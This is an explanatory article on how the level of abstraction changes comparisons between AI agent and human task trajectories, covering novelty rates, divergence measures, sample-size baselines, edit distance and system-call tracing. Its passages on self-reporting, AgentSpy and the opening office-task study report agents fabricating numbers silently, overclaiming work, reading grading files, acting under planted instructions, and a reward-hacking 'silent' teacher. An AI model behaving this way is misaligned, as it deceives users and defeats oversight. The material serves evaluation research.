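# Choosing the level of abstraction at which agent and human trajectories are compared

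## What is compared when an agent and a person do the same task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser, or a mouse and keyboard. To learn how agents work, and not only whether they succeed, researchers give the same task to agents and people and compare what they did. The results can help people decide, for example, which parts of a job to hand over to an agent, and can show whether agents find solutions that people have not found. Early in the comparison, researchers have to decide how much detail to keep, and a different choice can reverse the result.

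### What the records contain

A tool call is one request by an agent to use a tool, for instance to run a command or click a button. The model writes the request, a program called the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines a trajectory as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The trajectory is distinct from the outcome, since an agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

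An agent that runs commands gets text back, while a computer-use agent, which works through the same windows and buttons as a person, gets screenshots and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolling.

A person leaves no step-by-step record of a task unless someone installs recording software. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 people, three for each of 16 office tasks ranging from checking attendance data to designing a logo. Their software logged every mouse and keyboard action with a screenshot. They then ran four agents on the same tasks, producing 64 agent trajectories to compare with the 48 human ones.

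Human and agent records differ in both content and units. The human logs contain nothing equivalent to the reasoning that an agent writes out, and that reasoning can be unreliable evidence of what the agent did. One agent in the study could not read a set of scanned bills, made up plausible numbers, and never mentioned doing so in its written reasoning. An average human trajectory had 5,831 raw actions, which Wang and colleagues reduced to 981 by merging runs of keystrokes and scrolls and by turning quick pairs of clicks into double clicks. This merging is already a decision about how much detail to keep. The agents averaged 33.8 steps. Part of the gap is real efficiency, but part of it arises because an agent can type an entire file in one action, while a person's log records typing as a series of short phrases.

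### One small event at four levels

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log can store a click on a Save button and a press of Ctrl+S in the same fields without any sign that both actions save the document. Suppose three workers have each finished a report. One presses Ctrl+S in a word processor. Another opens the File menu with the mouse and clicks Save. The third, an agent, never opens the word processor and instead runs a short script that writes the text to disk.

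The table describes the three at four levels, which follow in outline the scheme that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built for desktop software.

| Level | Shortcut | Menu | Script | Which match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Press Ctrl+S | Point, click, point, click | Send one command | None |
| Effect on the program | Document saved | Menu opened, document saved | No change in the word processor; new file on disk | None in full, though shortcut and menu end the same way |
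| Method | Save from the word processor | Save from the word processor | Write the file with code | Shortcut and menu |
| Goal | Keep the report | Keep the report | Keep the report | All three |

Even in this small example, two of the rows are debatable. At the level of effects, the shortcut and the menu differ if the analyst compares the whole sequence, because the menu user also opened a menu. They match if the analyst compares only the last effect. At the level of method, an analyst could reasonably label all three "save the file", but one who wants to know whether agents work through code or through the interface would give the script its own label. An analyst who compares "at the method level" therefore needs to report the labels as well as the level.

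### Encodings and novelty

An encoding is a rule that turns a trajectory into a label or a sequence of labels, so that trajectories with the same result count as the same. Each row of the table is an encoding. Its level of abstraction is the amount of detail it keeps, and a higher level keeps less. The human trajectories or solutions against which researchers compare an agent's form the reference set. The novelty rate is the share of the agent's trajectories whose encoding appears nowhere in that set. If $f$ is the encoding, $R$ the reference set and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the agent's trajectories, then

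$$\text{novelty rate} = \frac{\text{number of } a_i \text{ with } f(a_i) \notin f(R)}{n}$$

where $f(R)$ stands for all the labels that the human trajectories receive.

Say that ten people save the report, six with the shortcut and four through the menu, and that an agent does the task twenty times, with the script in fifteen attempts and the shortcut in five. The agent's novelty rate is 75% at the levels of input, effect and method. At the level of the goal it is zero. The agent did exactly the same things in both calculations. (Merging labels can lower a novelty rate or leave it alone, but can never raise it.)

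The novelty rate answers only one of three questions that discussions of agents' originality tend to run together.

One question is how similar two trajectories are, which is a matter of degree. If an agent takes the same 200 steps as a person except for a single click, their trajectories are nearly identical. But the agent's trajectory still counts as novel if the encoding keeps every click and nobody in the reference set made that one.

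Another question is how much agents and people, as groups, differ in how often they do each thing. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that double clicks made up 8.8% of one agent's actions and 4.5% of those of sighted people. This is a real difference in habit, even though people double-click too. In the file-saving example, an agent that used the menu in all twenty attempts would differ sharply from the ten people, only four of whom used it, yet the agent's novelty rate would be zero.

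An agent's approach may also be absent from the reference set, which the novelty rate measures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counted 50 valid strategies that four language models together produced on 80 mathematics problems and that did not occur among the human solutions in the reference set. ("Strategy" is the usual word in this literature for an approach, the main idea by which someone solves a task, apart from wording, notation and tools.) This count does not show how often the models used a familiar strategy or how different the 50 strategies are from the human ones.

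### New to whom

Absence from a reference set is also weaker than novelty in the ordinary sense. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody else has had it, so far as we know. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The child's remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, since an idea nobody has had before must be new to its author.

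A novelty rate measured against human solutions is a proxy only for historical newness, so surprise and value need separate tests. Its accuracy depends heavily on the size of the reference set, because a solution missing from the set may still exist among those the researchers did not collect. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares agents in machine-learning competitions with between 877 and 3,747 public human notebooks per task. It notes that another benchmark, InnoGym, used between one and seven human solutions, and absence from so small a set is weak evidence that a solution is new.

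Psychological newness is harder to apply to a language model, whose training data may include thousands of similar solutions. Bhushan and colleagues define it much more narrowly than Boden does, calling an attempt P-creative to the extent that it differs from the agent's own earlier attempts in the same run. They keep Boden's claim that H-creativity is a special case of P-creativity, but under their definition the claim holds only the first time an idea appears. If an agent's second attempt used an idea found in no human notebook and its fifth attempt repeated it, the fifth would be historically new but not new for the agent. They score complete attempts at a solution because they think creativity has no meaning at the scale of a single action, which seems right for something as small as a keystroke.

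### The dilemma

A detailed record makes everyone differ, people from one another included. A brief summary makes everyone agree.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues paired trajectories from the same tasks and counted the positions at which their labels matched. When the labels described recorded inputs, two sighted people matched at only 53% of positions on average, even though every ordinary keystroke had the same label, "keypress". The agent that used a mouse and keyboard matched sighted people at 35%. When the labels described methods, the two figures were 72% and 69%. At that level, sighted people, blind people using screen readers and two quite different agents were all about equally similar, with every average between 61% and 72%.

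The contrast is even larger for the office tasks. At the top level of description, Wang and colleagues found that agents and people shared 83.0% of their steps, about the same as the 84.0% shared among people who worked without AI. One level down, agents shared 34.9% of their steps with people who used programming tools and 7.1% with people who did not. A writer could therefore use the same recordings to report that agents work the way people do, by quoting the 83.0%, or that they work almost entirely differently, by quoting the 7.1%.

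### Why the level matters for the dispute about human text

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and researchers have long disagreed about whether this keeps models close to what people already do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that today's models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation, and that while this remains true they will never get far beyond the human data. A commenter replied that this confuses the claim that models will not think very differently from people with the claim that they can only reuse what they have read. People invented writing, the commenter argued, so a perfect imitator of people would invent things too. Byrnes answered with a narrower claim, that models have no counterpart to the way people keep learning and building on their own discoveries over years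 and generations. The commenter's distinction still holds, because an agent could reason in thoroughly human ways and reach a solution no human has reached, or take a very odd path to a solution everybody knows.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, argues that training a system to be indistinguishable from people tends to make it safer. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. This argument requires the system to resemble people in its aims and large-scale conduct. It would still hold if an observer could pick out the agent within seconds because it saved its report with a script. The argument covers only systems trained to imitate, however, and current agents get a growing share of their training from trial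 and error with rewards.

Training on human text does not by itself establish how an agent's behavior compares with a person's. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues against the idea that a model must produce "the average of the internet". The samples people see under one choice of prompt and settings are not the whole range of continuations the model has learned. The comparison therefore has to examine what the systems actually produce, which again requires choosing a level of abstraction.

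Whether an AI's proof counts as new depends on the level at which it is compared with human work. In 2026 Nature reported that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, had used ChatGPT to solve one of the problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a strategy that surprised specialists. According to Physics World, earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems had used standard techniques, but this one abandoned the probability-based framing from which human mathematicians had always started. The proof was therefore new in its approach. It would also count as new in its wording, but so would nearly any proof. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from before the AI proofs of autumn 2026, sets a higher bar. It grants that AI systems combine existing ideas in novel ways but reserves "true novelty" for new theories and concepts, so a new route through known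 mathematics would not qualify.

Researchers have proposed five main ways to set the level. The most literal is to compare recorded actions, so that trajectories match only where the clicks, keystrokes or tool calls do. A second is to translate those actions into a predefined vocabulary of methods, such as "search" or "edit". A third needs no vocabulary, because an algorithm clusters similar trajectories and each cluster counts as one approach. A fourth is to have a language model divide each trajectory into steps and describe in ordinary words what each step was for. The fifth is to compare trajectories at several levels and report at which levels differences appear and disappear.

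## How the encoding changes what counts as novel

Researchers end up deciding which trajectories match with any of the five methods. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, can show four such decisions applied to the same trajectories.

Suppose ten people and ten runs of an agent get the same sales spreadsheet, in which some rows appear twice. The task is to remove the duplicate rows and report the total. Six people use the menus, three write formulas and one writes a short script. The agent writes a script in all ten runs. In nine of them, the script deletes the duplicates and adds up the rest. In the tenth, it prints a number the agent made up.

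### One spreadsheet, four encodings

Unlike the novelty rate, total variation distance takes account of how often each label occurs. If $p(x)$ is the share of the people's trajectories with label $x$, and $q(x)$ the share of the agent's, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

The measure is 0 when every label is equally common in both groups and 1 when they share no labels. The factor of one half corrects for double counting, since the agent's excess share under some labels equals its shortfall under others.

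If each trajectory is labeled with its exact log, including every click and pause, all twenty trajectories get different labels. Ten of the labels each contain a proportion of 0.1 of the human trajectories and none of the agent's, while the other ten each contain 0.1 of the agent's and none of the human ones. The distance is therefore ½(10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1) = 1, and the novelty rate is 10/10.

If the label is the tool, the distance is ½(|0.6 − 0| + |0.3 − 0| + |0.1 − 1|) = 0.9. The novelty rate drops to 0/10 because one person also wrote a script.

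If trajectories are labelled by method, all ten people and nine of the ten agent runs compute the total, while one run invents it. The distance is ½(|1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1|) = 0.1, and the novelty rate is 1/10. If they are labelled by goal, every person and every run produces a total, so both figures are 0.

The last column of the table shows the share of people who would themselves count as novel under the same test, meaning that none of the other nine people has their label.

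| Encoding | People | Agent | Novelty rate | Distance | People new to the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact log | 10 different logs | 10 other logs | 10/10 | 1 | 10/10 |
| Tool | Menus 6, formulas 3, script 1 | Script 10 | 0/10 | 0.9 | 1/10 |
| Method | Compute 10 | Compute 9, invent 1 | 1/10 | 0.1 | 0/10 |
| Goal | Hand in a total 10 | Hand in a total 10 | 0/10 | 0 | 0/10 |

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) give the distance a practical meaning in their textbook *Information Theory*. A referee sees only a label and has to guess whether a person or the agent produced it. The lowest possible sum of the referee's error rates on people and on the agent is 1 minus the distance. With tool labels, the best rule is to guess "agent" whenever the label is "script". That rule is wrong about one person in ten and never about the agent, so the errors sum to 0.1. With method labels, the lowest possible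 sum is 0.9, hardly better than the 1 from flipping a coin.

### What merging labels does

Suppose the analyst merges the labels for formulas and scripts into one label, "written instructions". People's shares are then 0.6 for menus and 0.4 for written instructions, while the agent's are 0 and 1, so the distance falls from 0.9 to 0.6. People use formulas more than the agent does and scripts less, so the two differences partly cancel when the labels are merged. Merging menus with formulas would have left the distance at 0.9, because people use both more than the agent does.

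A merger can therefore shrink the distance or leave it alone. It can never increase it, because for any two labels

$$|(p_1+p_2)-(q_1+q_2)| \le |p_1-q_1|+|p_2-q_2|$$

This is a simple case of the data-processing inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu prove for a family of measures and for random relabelling as well as merging. A labeller who sees only the finer labels, and who makes mistakes at the same rate for people and agents, cannot make the two groups more different on average, though in a sample of twenty, chance can still increase the measured difference. The guarantee does not hold if the labeller knows which trajectories are the agent's.

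The novelty rate cannot rise either, since trajectories that match still match after any merger.

Merging labels makes any two groups look more alike, or at least no less alike, so part of the convergence that researchers find at higher levels of abstraction comes from the encoding itself. Because this also happens when both groups are people, a high-level similarity score between agents and humans means little without the score for two groups of people at the same level.

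The rule needs care when an encoding produces a sequence of labels. If a person clicks, types and saves, and an agent clicks, scrolls and saves, their sequences match at two of three positions. Merging "click" and "type" into "edit" leaves that count unchanged. But if the analyst also writes repeated labels only once, the person's sequence becomes "edit, save" and the agent's "edit, scroll, save". These match only at the first position, because dropping the repeat moved the person's "save" from third to second.

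An encoding with few labels can still give a large distance. The two labels "script" and "no script" preserve the full 0.9. There is always a two-label encoding that preserves the whole distance. It puts the labels that are more common among people than among agents in one group and the rest in the other. This makes it easy to cheat, even by accident, because an analyst who chooses the groups after seeing the exact logs can get a distance of 1 between any two sets of workers whose logs all differ, including two random sets of office workers. Fixing the labels before looking at the logs is much safer.

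### Levels that do not form a ladder

The novelty rate rises from 0/10 in the table's tool row to 1/10 in its method row. Merging tool labels could not have raised the rate, but the method labels are not a merger of the tool labels. The method label "compute" groups menus, formulas and nine of the agent's scripts, which the tool labels keep separate. The tool label "script" covers both the runs in which the agent computed the total and the one in which it invented the total, a distinction that only the method labels preserve.

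An analyst could keep both distinctions by labelling each trajectory with its tool and its method. The novelty rate would then be 1/10, because nobody else wrote a script that invents a total, and the distance would be ½(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.1) = 0.9. Tool labels and method labels are each formed by merging these combined labels, so neither can give a higher novelty rate or distance than the combination does. But neither is a merger of the other, so no such limit holds between them. Here, switching from tool labels to method labels lowers the distance from 0.9 to 0.1 but raises the novelty rate, so the agent looks more human under method labels if judged by distance and under tool labels if judged by novelty rate.

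People often write the labels for each level of abstraction separately and with different questions in mind, so the labels at a higher level often don't just merge those from the level below. Some draw on information outside the lower level. For example, two logs may both show someone typing 4,310 into a cell, when in one case the number is a sum and in the other a guess. If the analyst can tell them apart only by checking the total against the spreadsheet, the label for the method contains information that the log of actions lacks. Novelty can therefore rise even when moving from the exact log to a higher level.

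### How new people are to one another

The last column of the table is a held-out human baseline, which counts the people whose label no one else shares. With exact logs the baseline is 10/10, so the agent's 10/10 is not evidence that it works differently from people. With method labels the baseline is zero, so the one invented total stands out.

The tool row needs a correction because the agent was compared with ten people, while each held-out person was compared with nine. The analyst can correct for this by leaving out one person at a time and comparing the agent with the other nine. None of the agent's ten runs is novel when the script writer is included, but all ten are when the script writer is left out, so the agent's original score of zero depended on that one person. The script writer is left out of one comparison in ten, which makes the agent's average 1/10, the same as the human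 baseline.

The baseline has a second use, as an estimate of what the sample of people has missed. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, define the missing mass as the probability that a fresh draw is absent from the sample. Counting how many people in the sample have a label missing from it is no help, since the answer is always zero. Leaving one person out gets around this. A person's label is absent from the others' exactly when it occurs once in the whole sample, so the held-out rate is

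$$\frac{\text{number of labels that occur exactly once}}{\text{number of people}}$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate. With tool labels it is 1/10, so judging by these ten people, someone new would have about a 10% chance of using a tool that none of them used.

Data from ten people estimate how likely a tenth person is to be new relative to the other nine, not how likely an eleventh is to be new relative to all ten. *Forking* (2026) shows that the expected share of once-only labels among $n+1$ draws exactly equals the expected missing mass after $n$ draws. The share of once-only labels among $n$ draws therefore slightly overestimates the missing mass after those draws, by at most $1/n$ on average.

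Chance is a bigger problem. A guarantee that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates from earlier work puts the estimate, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, within

$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the truth. For ten people and 95% confidence this comes to about 1.7, which is useless for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take roughly 2,600 people. The bound covers the worst case and typical errors are smaller, but a baseline from ten people is still rough. With three people per task, the number that Wang and colleagues hired, the baseline for a single task can only be 0, 1/3 or 1.

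The baseline depends on the encoding as much as the novelty rate does. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use a related method to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has yet to find. They match fragments from different runs by word overlap. Two rewordings of one idea with few words in common would then count as two fragments, each seen once, and push the estimate up. Their formula estimates a minimum for the total number of distinct labels from the number seen $S$, the number seen once $f_1$ and the number seen twice $f_2$:

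$$S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

Applied to the ten people with the spreadsheet, it gives 3 tools and 55 exact logs.

Researchers can still use a held-out baseline when they ask whether a trajectory is close to some person's instead of whether it has an identical label. Feldman and colleagues proved that for any rule about what counts as close, leaving one observation out estimates the probability of landing near the sample with a mean squared error proportional to at most $1/n$. Quadrupling the number of people therefore halves the guaranteed limit on the typical error. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studied the chance of landing near something seen exactly $k$ times and found that the order of the worst-case error is the same even when one trajectory is close to several people's. Both results require the analyst to fix the rule of closeness in advance, so the guarantee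 no longer applies if the analyst tunes the threshold on the same trajectories.

The comparison with held-out people is also limited because ten runs of one agent are more like ten attempts by one person than single attempts by ten people. If the script writer did the task ten times, always with a script, and the analyst compared those attempts with the other nine people's, the novelty rate would be 10/10. A rate far above the baseline shows that the agent falls outside the human sample more often than people do, but it does not prove that no person works that way.

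### Why few people make an agent look original

If a share $s$ of people would use an approach, the chance that a random sample of $n$ people includes nobody who would use it is $(1-s)^n$. For an approach that one person in ten would use, this chance is 48% for a sample of seven, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty.

Suppose one person in ten in the wider population writes scripts, and researchers repeat the spreadsheet study many times with ten new people each time. Although the agent always writes scripts, the researchers would report a novelty rate of 0/10 in about two thirds of their studies and 10/10 in the rest.

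*The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives formulas for equally common types that show how a small sample can mislead. If twenty approaches are each used by one person in twenty, a sample of ten people misses twelve of them on average. An agent that chose among the twenty exactly as people do would still have an expected novelty rate of 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The expected rate for a held-out person would be 63%, and only that comparison shows that the agent's 60% is not unusual.

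Small samples inflate the total variation distance too. If the analyst randomly divides the ten people with the spreadsheet into two groups of five and compares the two groups' tools, the distance averages 0.35.

### A rare plan in ordinary text

Some comparisons do without labels and measure how closely a model's text follows a reference, token by token. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step.) The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

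$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages, over the agent's behavior, the logarithm of how many times more often the agent does each thing than people do. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the agent ever does something that people never do. With the tool labels, it is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With the method labels, it is infinite because the agent invented one total, even though the total variation distance has dropped to 0.1.

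The $x$ in the formula can also be a whole trajectory. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, given the text so far. Researchers often divide this sum by the number of tokens, which can make a large difference in behavior look very small.

Take another invented case. People choose a certain plan once in 148 times. An agent always chooses it, and otherwise writes exactly as people do when they follow that plan. The agent then produces each trajectory that follows the plan 148 times as often as people do, so $q(x)=148\,p(x)$ and

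$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln 148=\ln 148\approx 5.0 \text{ nats}$$

If the trajectories are 1,000 tokens long, that is 0.005 nats per token. But the total variation distance between the agent's trajectories and people's is 1 − 1/148, or 0.993. In a sample of ten people, there is a 93% chance that nobody used the plan, in which case the agent's novelty rate at the level of plans would be 100%.

A small per-token divergence can be misleading. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. If every token had a divergence of 0.005 nats, the distance at each token would be at most 0.05, which sounds like near-perfect imitation. For the whole trajectory's 5 nats, the bound is 1.58, which provides no information because the distance can never exceed 1.

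In practice, the divergence tends to be concentrated in a few places. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a language model before and after training with rewards for correct answers. On competition mathematics problems, the two versions had nearly the same next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. When the researchers inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's text as it wrote, they recovered the performance gain. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's text erased the gain. The study compared two models, not a model with people, but it shows that two systems can agree almost everywhere and still differ at the few choices that matter for performance.

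Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed how training can exploit this. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and capped its KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token chat. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the trained teachers' divergence came early, when they switched to saying nothing, and staying silent afterwards added little. When chats were longer but the total cap stayed the same, divergence per token fell, but silence became no rarer, and under the 20-nat cap it became more common. A total divergence of 10 nats is enough to make something with a probability of 1 in 22,026 certain, and the researchers advise thinking in terms of the total.

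Their cap kept the teacher close to a model that imitates human text, but not necessarily close to people. The researchers doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. KL divergence allows such a gap because two systems can both be very close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. For example, if people never do something that the imitator does once in a million times, an agent that copies the imitator perfectly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people.

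## Comparing recorded actions

Comparing recorded actions leaves less room for opinion than the other four methods. A log shows which command an agent ran and when, and nobody has to decide what the command was for. Two researchers who apply the same formula to the same log get the same number. The agent also cannot change that number by giving a misleading account of its work.

Agents' accounts of their own work are misleading often enough to matter. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment between agent and developer. Agents claim successes they did not achieve. They also claim actions they never performed, according to the survey of earlier work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026).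 *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and the report, which the agent writes, from the log of tool calls it executes. An analyst who uses only the log can ignore the agent's claims about its work.

The log is no protection against invented content, however, since a guessed total and a calculated one can leave the same keystrokes.

### Lining up two sequences

Suppose a person and an agent each correct a misspelt name in a document. The person opens the file, scrolls to the name, clicks on it, types the correction and saves. The agent opens the file, searches for the name, clicks on it, types the correction, checks the result and saves.

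| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | open | scroll | click | type | – | save |
| Agent | open | search | click | type | check | save |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. For the two sequences here, it is 2. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the longer sequence, which gives 2/6, or 0.33.

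A computer finds the cheapest alignment by solving the problem for the beginnings of the two sequences and working forward. If $C_{k,m}$ is the lowest cost of matching the first $k$ actions of one sequence with the first $m$ of the other, then

$$C_{k,m}=\min\{1+C_{k-1,m},\; 1+C_{k,m-1},\; s+C_{k-1,m-1}\}$$

The three options are to skip an action in one sequence, skip an action in the other, or pair the two actions at a substitution cost $s$. Matching a sequence against an empty one adds 1 per action. In the simplest version, $s$ is 0 for identical actions and 1 for different ones, but the analyst has to decide which actions count as identical. *AgentLTL* (2026), which uses edit distance to reward agents for keeping to a reference sequence of tool calls, sets $s$ to 0.5 when the tool is the same but its inputs differ. If the person typed one missing letter and the agent retyped the whole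 name, the distance between their sequences is 2 when the analyst ignores the text, 2.5 under this rule, and 3 when any difference counts in full. The choice of $s$ therefore sets a level of abstraction, even in a measure this literal.

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive actions. With $n = 2$, the person's trajectory contains four pairs and the agent's contains five, and the only pair they share is "click, type". That is one of eight distinct pairs, so the distance between the two sets is 7/8, or 0.88. The trajectories looked fairly close by edit distance but look almost unrelated by this measure, because substituting a single action changes both pairs that contain it.

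Longer sequences of actions can reveal working habits. In logs of a coding agent, *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) found the sequence "explore, edit, verify, edit" about twice as often in successful attempts as in failed ones (frequencies of 0.515 and 0.251). But the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Four kinds of action can form 16 pairs, 256 sequences of four and 1,024 sequences of five. Someone who gave an agent ten tasks a day would need roughly a year to collect reliable statistics on sequences of four.

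Counts ignore order altogether. The total variation distance between the person's mix of actions and the agent's is 1/3. Action entropy summarizes a single mix:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of actions of type $i$. The person's five different actions give $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, and the agent's six give 2.58. Entropy measures variety and not resemblance, since any five different actions score 2.32 bits, including five that the person never used.

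All these measures except entropy count unavoidable shared actions as similarity. Both workers had to open and save the file, and without those two actions their edit distance rises from 2/6 to 2/4. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) therefore excludes the tools that every successful model used on a task before comparing the models' tool choices. No single measure captures every aspect of behavior, and *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) separately reports edit distance, shared pairs, action frequencies and how often two agents differ in their first action. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues similarly treat order, recurring patterns and effort separately.

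Comparing recorded actions is probably fairest when people and agents have the same controls. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced programmers and a set of agents 84 tasks in 15 text-based programs, with a keyboard as the only input. On a scale where 100 means identical, the median similarity between key sequences was 34.07 for one agent paired with a person and 28.57 for two people. None of the four measures of similarity showed a reliable gap between the two kinds of pair. Repeated runs of the agent were far more similar to each other, with scores between 73.86 and 85.71.

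Compared key by key, this agent's sequences were no further from people's than people's were from one another's, but its mix of keys was quite different. Printable characters made up 73.6% of the agent's input and 42.6% of people's, while keys for moving around the screen made up 14.2% of the agent's and 42.4% of people's. Some of the similarity in sequence may come from text that the task required everyone to type. With scores around 30, people also could not have resembled one another much more than they resembled the agent.

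### Recording beneath the agent's log

An ordinary agent log records activity only at the level of tool calls. If the agent runs a helper script, the log shows the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files it opened or the websites it contacted. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Programs make these requests whether the agent acts directly or through a script.

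AgentSpy runs each agent in an isolated virtual machine. It starts recording after the machine is ready and stops before collecting the results, so that neither setup nor collection is mistaken for the agent's behavior. It logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and of every process the agent starts, apart from very frequent calls that name no file, program or host. It then turns this log into a star-shaped graph with the run at the center. Each spoke leads to a command the agent ran, a file it read or wrote, or a host it contacted, with a count of how many times this happened. In one run, an agent looked up seven titles from a bibliography with a single piece of code. The agent's own log showed one action, while the graph showed 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications.

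The graph leaves out the order of events and the process behind each one, so two runs that use the same resources in a different order look identical. Bühler and colleagues preferred the graph to a tree of processes because process numbers change from run to run, while file names stay the same.

To compare two runs, AgentSpy takes one type of resource at a time and calculates each resource's share of the uses in each run. It adds up the smaller of the two shares for every resource, adds up the larger ones, and divides the first sum by the second. Since the shares in each run sum to 1, the result depends only on the total variation distance between the runs:

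$$\text{similarity}=\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{1+\mathrm{TV}}$$

The overall score is the average of this figure for commands, files and hosts. The formula uses shares, so a run that contacts one host 10 times and another twice scores 1 against a run that contacts the same hosts 20 and 4 times.

Bühler and colleagues tested the measure on 77 tasks, which three language models each attempted three times. Nobody knew in advance which runs were alike, so the researchers assumed that runs of the same task were more alike than runs of different tasks. They compared sets of three runs of one task with sets in which one or two runs came from another task. The unmixed set had the higher similarity in 92.2% of comparisons. For one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra, average similarity was 0.60 for unmixed sets and 0.30 for mixed ones.

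This test was fairly easy because the second task was always the one whose supplied guidance least resembled the first's. It shows that the graphs can distinguish different tasks, but not that they can distinguish two approaches to the same task. The only evidence for the latter is a suggestive example from three successful runs of the bibliography task. Two of the runs had a command similarity of 0.67, and the third, which also included ordinary web searches, scored 0.36 against each of them.

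The more striking results come from 88 combinations of task and model for which all three runs passed every outcome test. Two of the researchers independently read AgentSpy's reports on these runs. In 18% of the combinations, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, most often contact with online services. In 7%, the agent read files used for grading in at least one run. In 17%, at least one run reached the result without some or all of the guidance that developers had supplied.

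These findings depend on human judgment, however, because system calls are not labelled "unrelated". Two readers decided which activities were unrelated, and they consulted an agent's ordinary log when its intent was unclear. They agreed almost perfectly, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.96 and 0.92, where 1 means that raters always agree and 0 means that they agree only as often as chance would produce.

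A separate security analysis used fixed rules instead of readers to check the system calls. The rules caught 14 of the 18 harmful actions that agents carried out under planted instructions and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses were changes inside the agent's permitted workspace that would do damage only later. A rule about single calls could not distinguish these changes from ordinary work.

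### Records need rules before anyone can compare them

Bühler and colleagues compared agents with agents, all running in the same software. When a comparison includes people, researchers must first decide what counts as one action. Hu and colleagues counted typing "Abc" as four key events, because the capital needs the Shift key, and expanded an agent's single typing request in the same way. Wang and colleagues merged actions, which removed 83.2% of those in an average human trajectory. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues collapsed consecutive pointer movements, because recording programs log them at different rates and the raw counts would depend partly on the program used.

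The rules for grouping recorded events into actions can affect the result. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) compared four agents with 339 recordings of sighted people on 43 Windows tasks, using eight kinds of action. They merged a person's keystrokes into one text entry unless the gap between them exceeded 0.75 seconds, so a typist who paused to think produced two actions instead of one. The average edit distance was 0.344 between two people and ranged from 0.511 to 0.612 between agents and people, even though three of the four agents were meant to imitate a human user.

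Much of that difference may be real, but part of it reflects how the study represented and compared actions. The human recordings, as processed for the study, contained no double clicks or right clicks, so any double click by an agent counted as something no person had done. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that these zeros reflect how the data represent actions. Their edit distance also covers only as many actions as the shorter sequence contains. On average, people took about 30 actions and the three agents with reported lengths took 16 to 19, so the comparison left out a good part of the human work.

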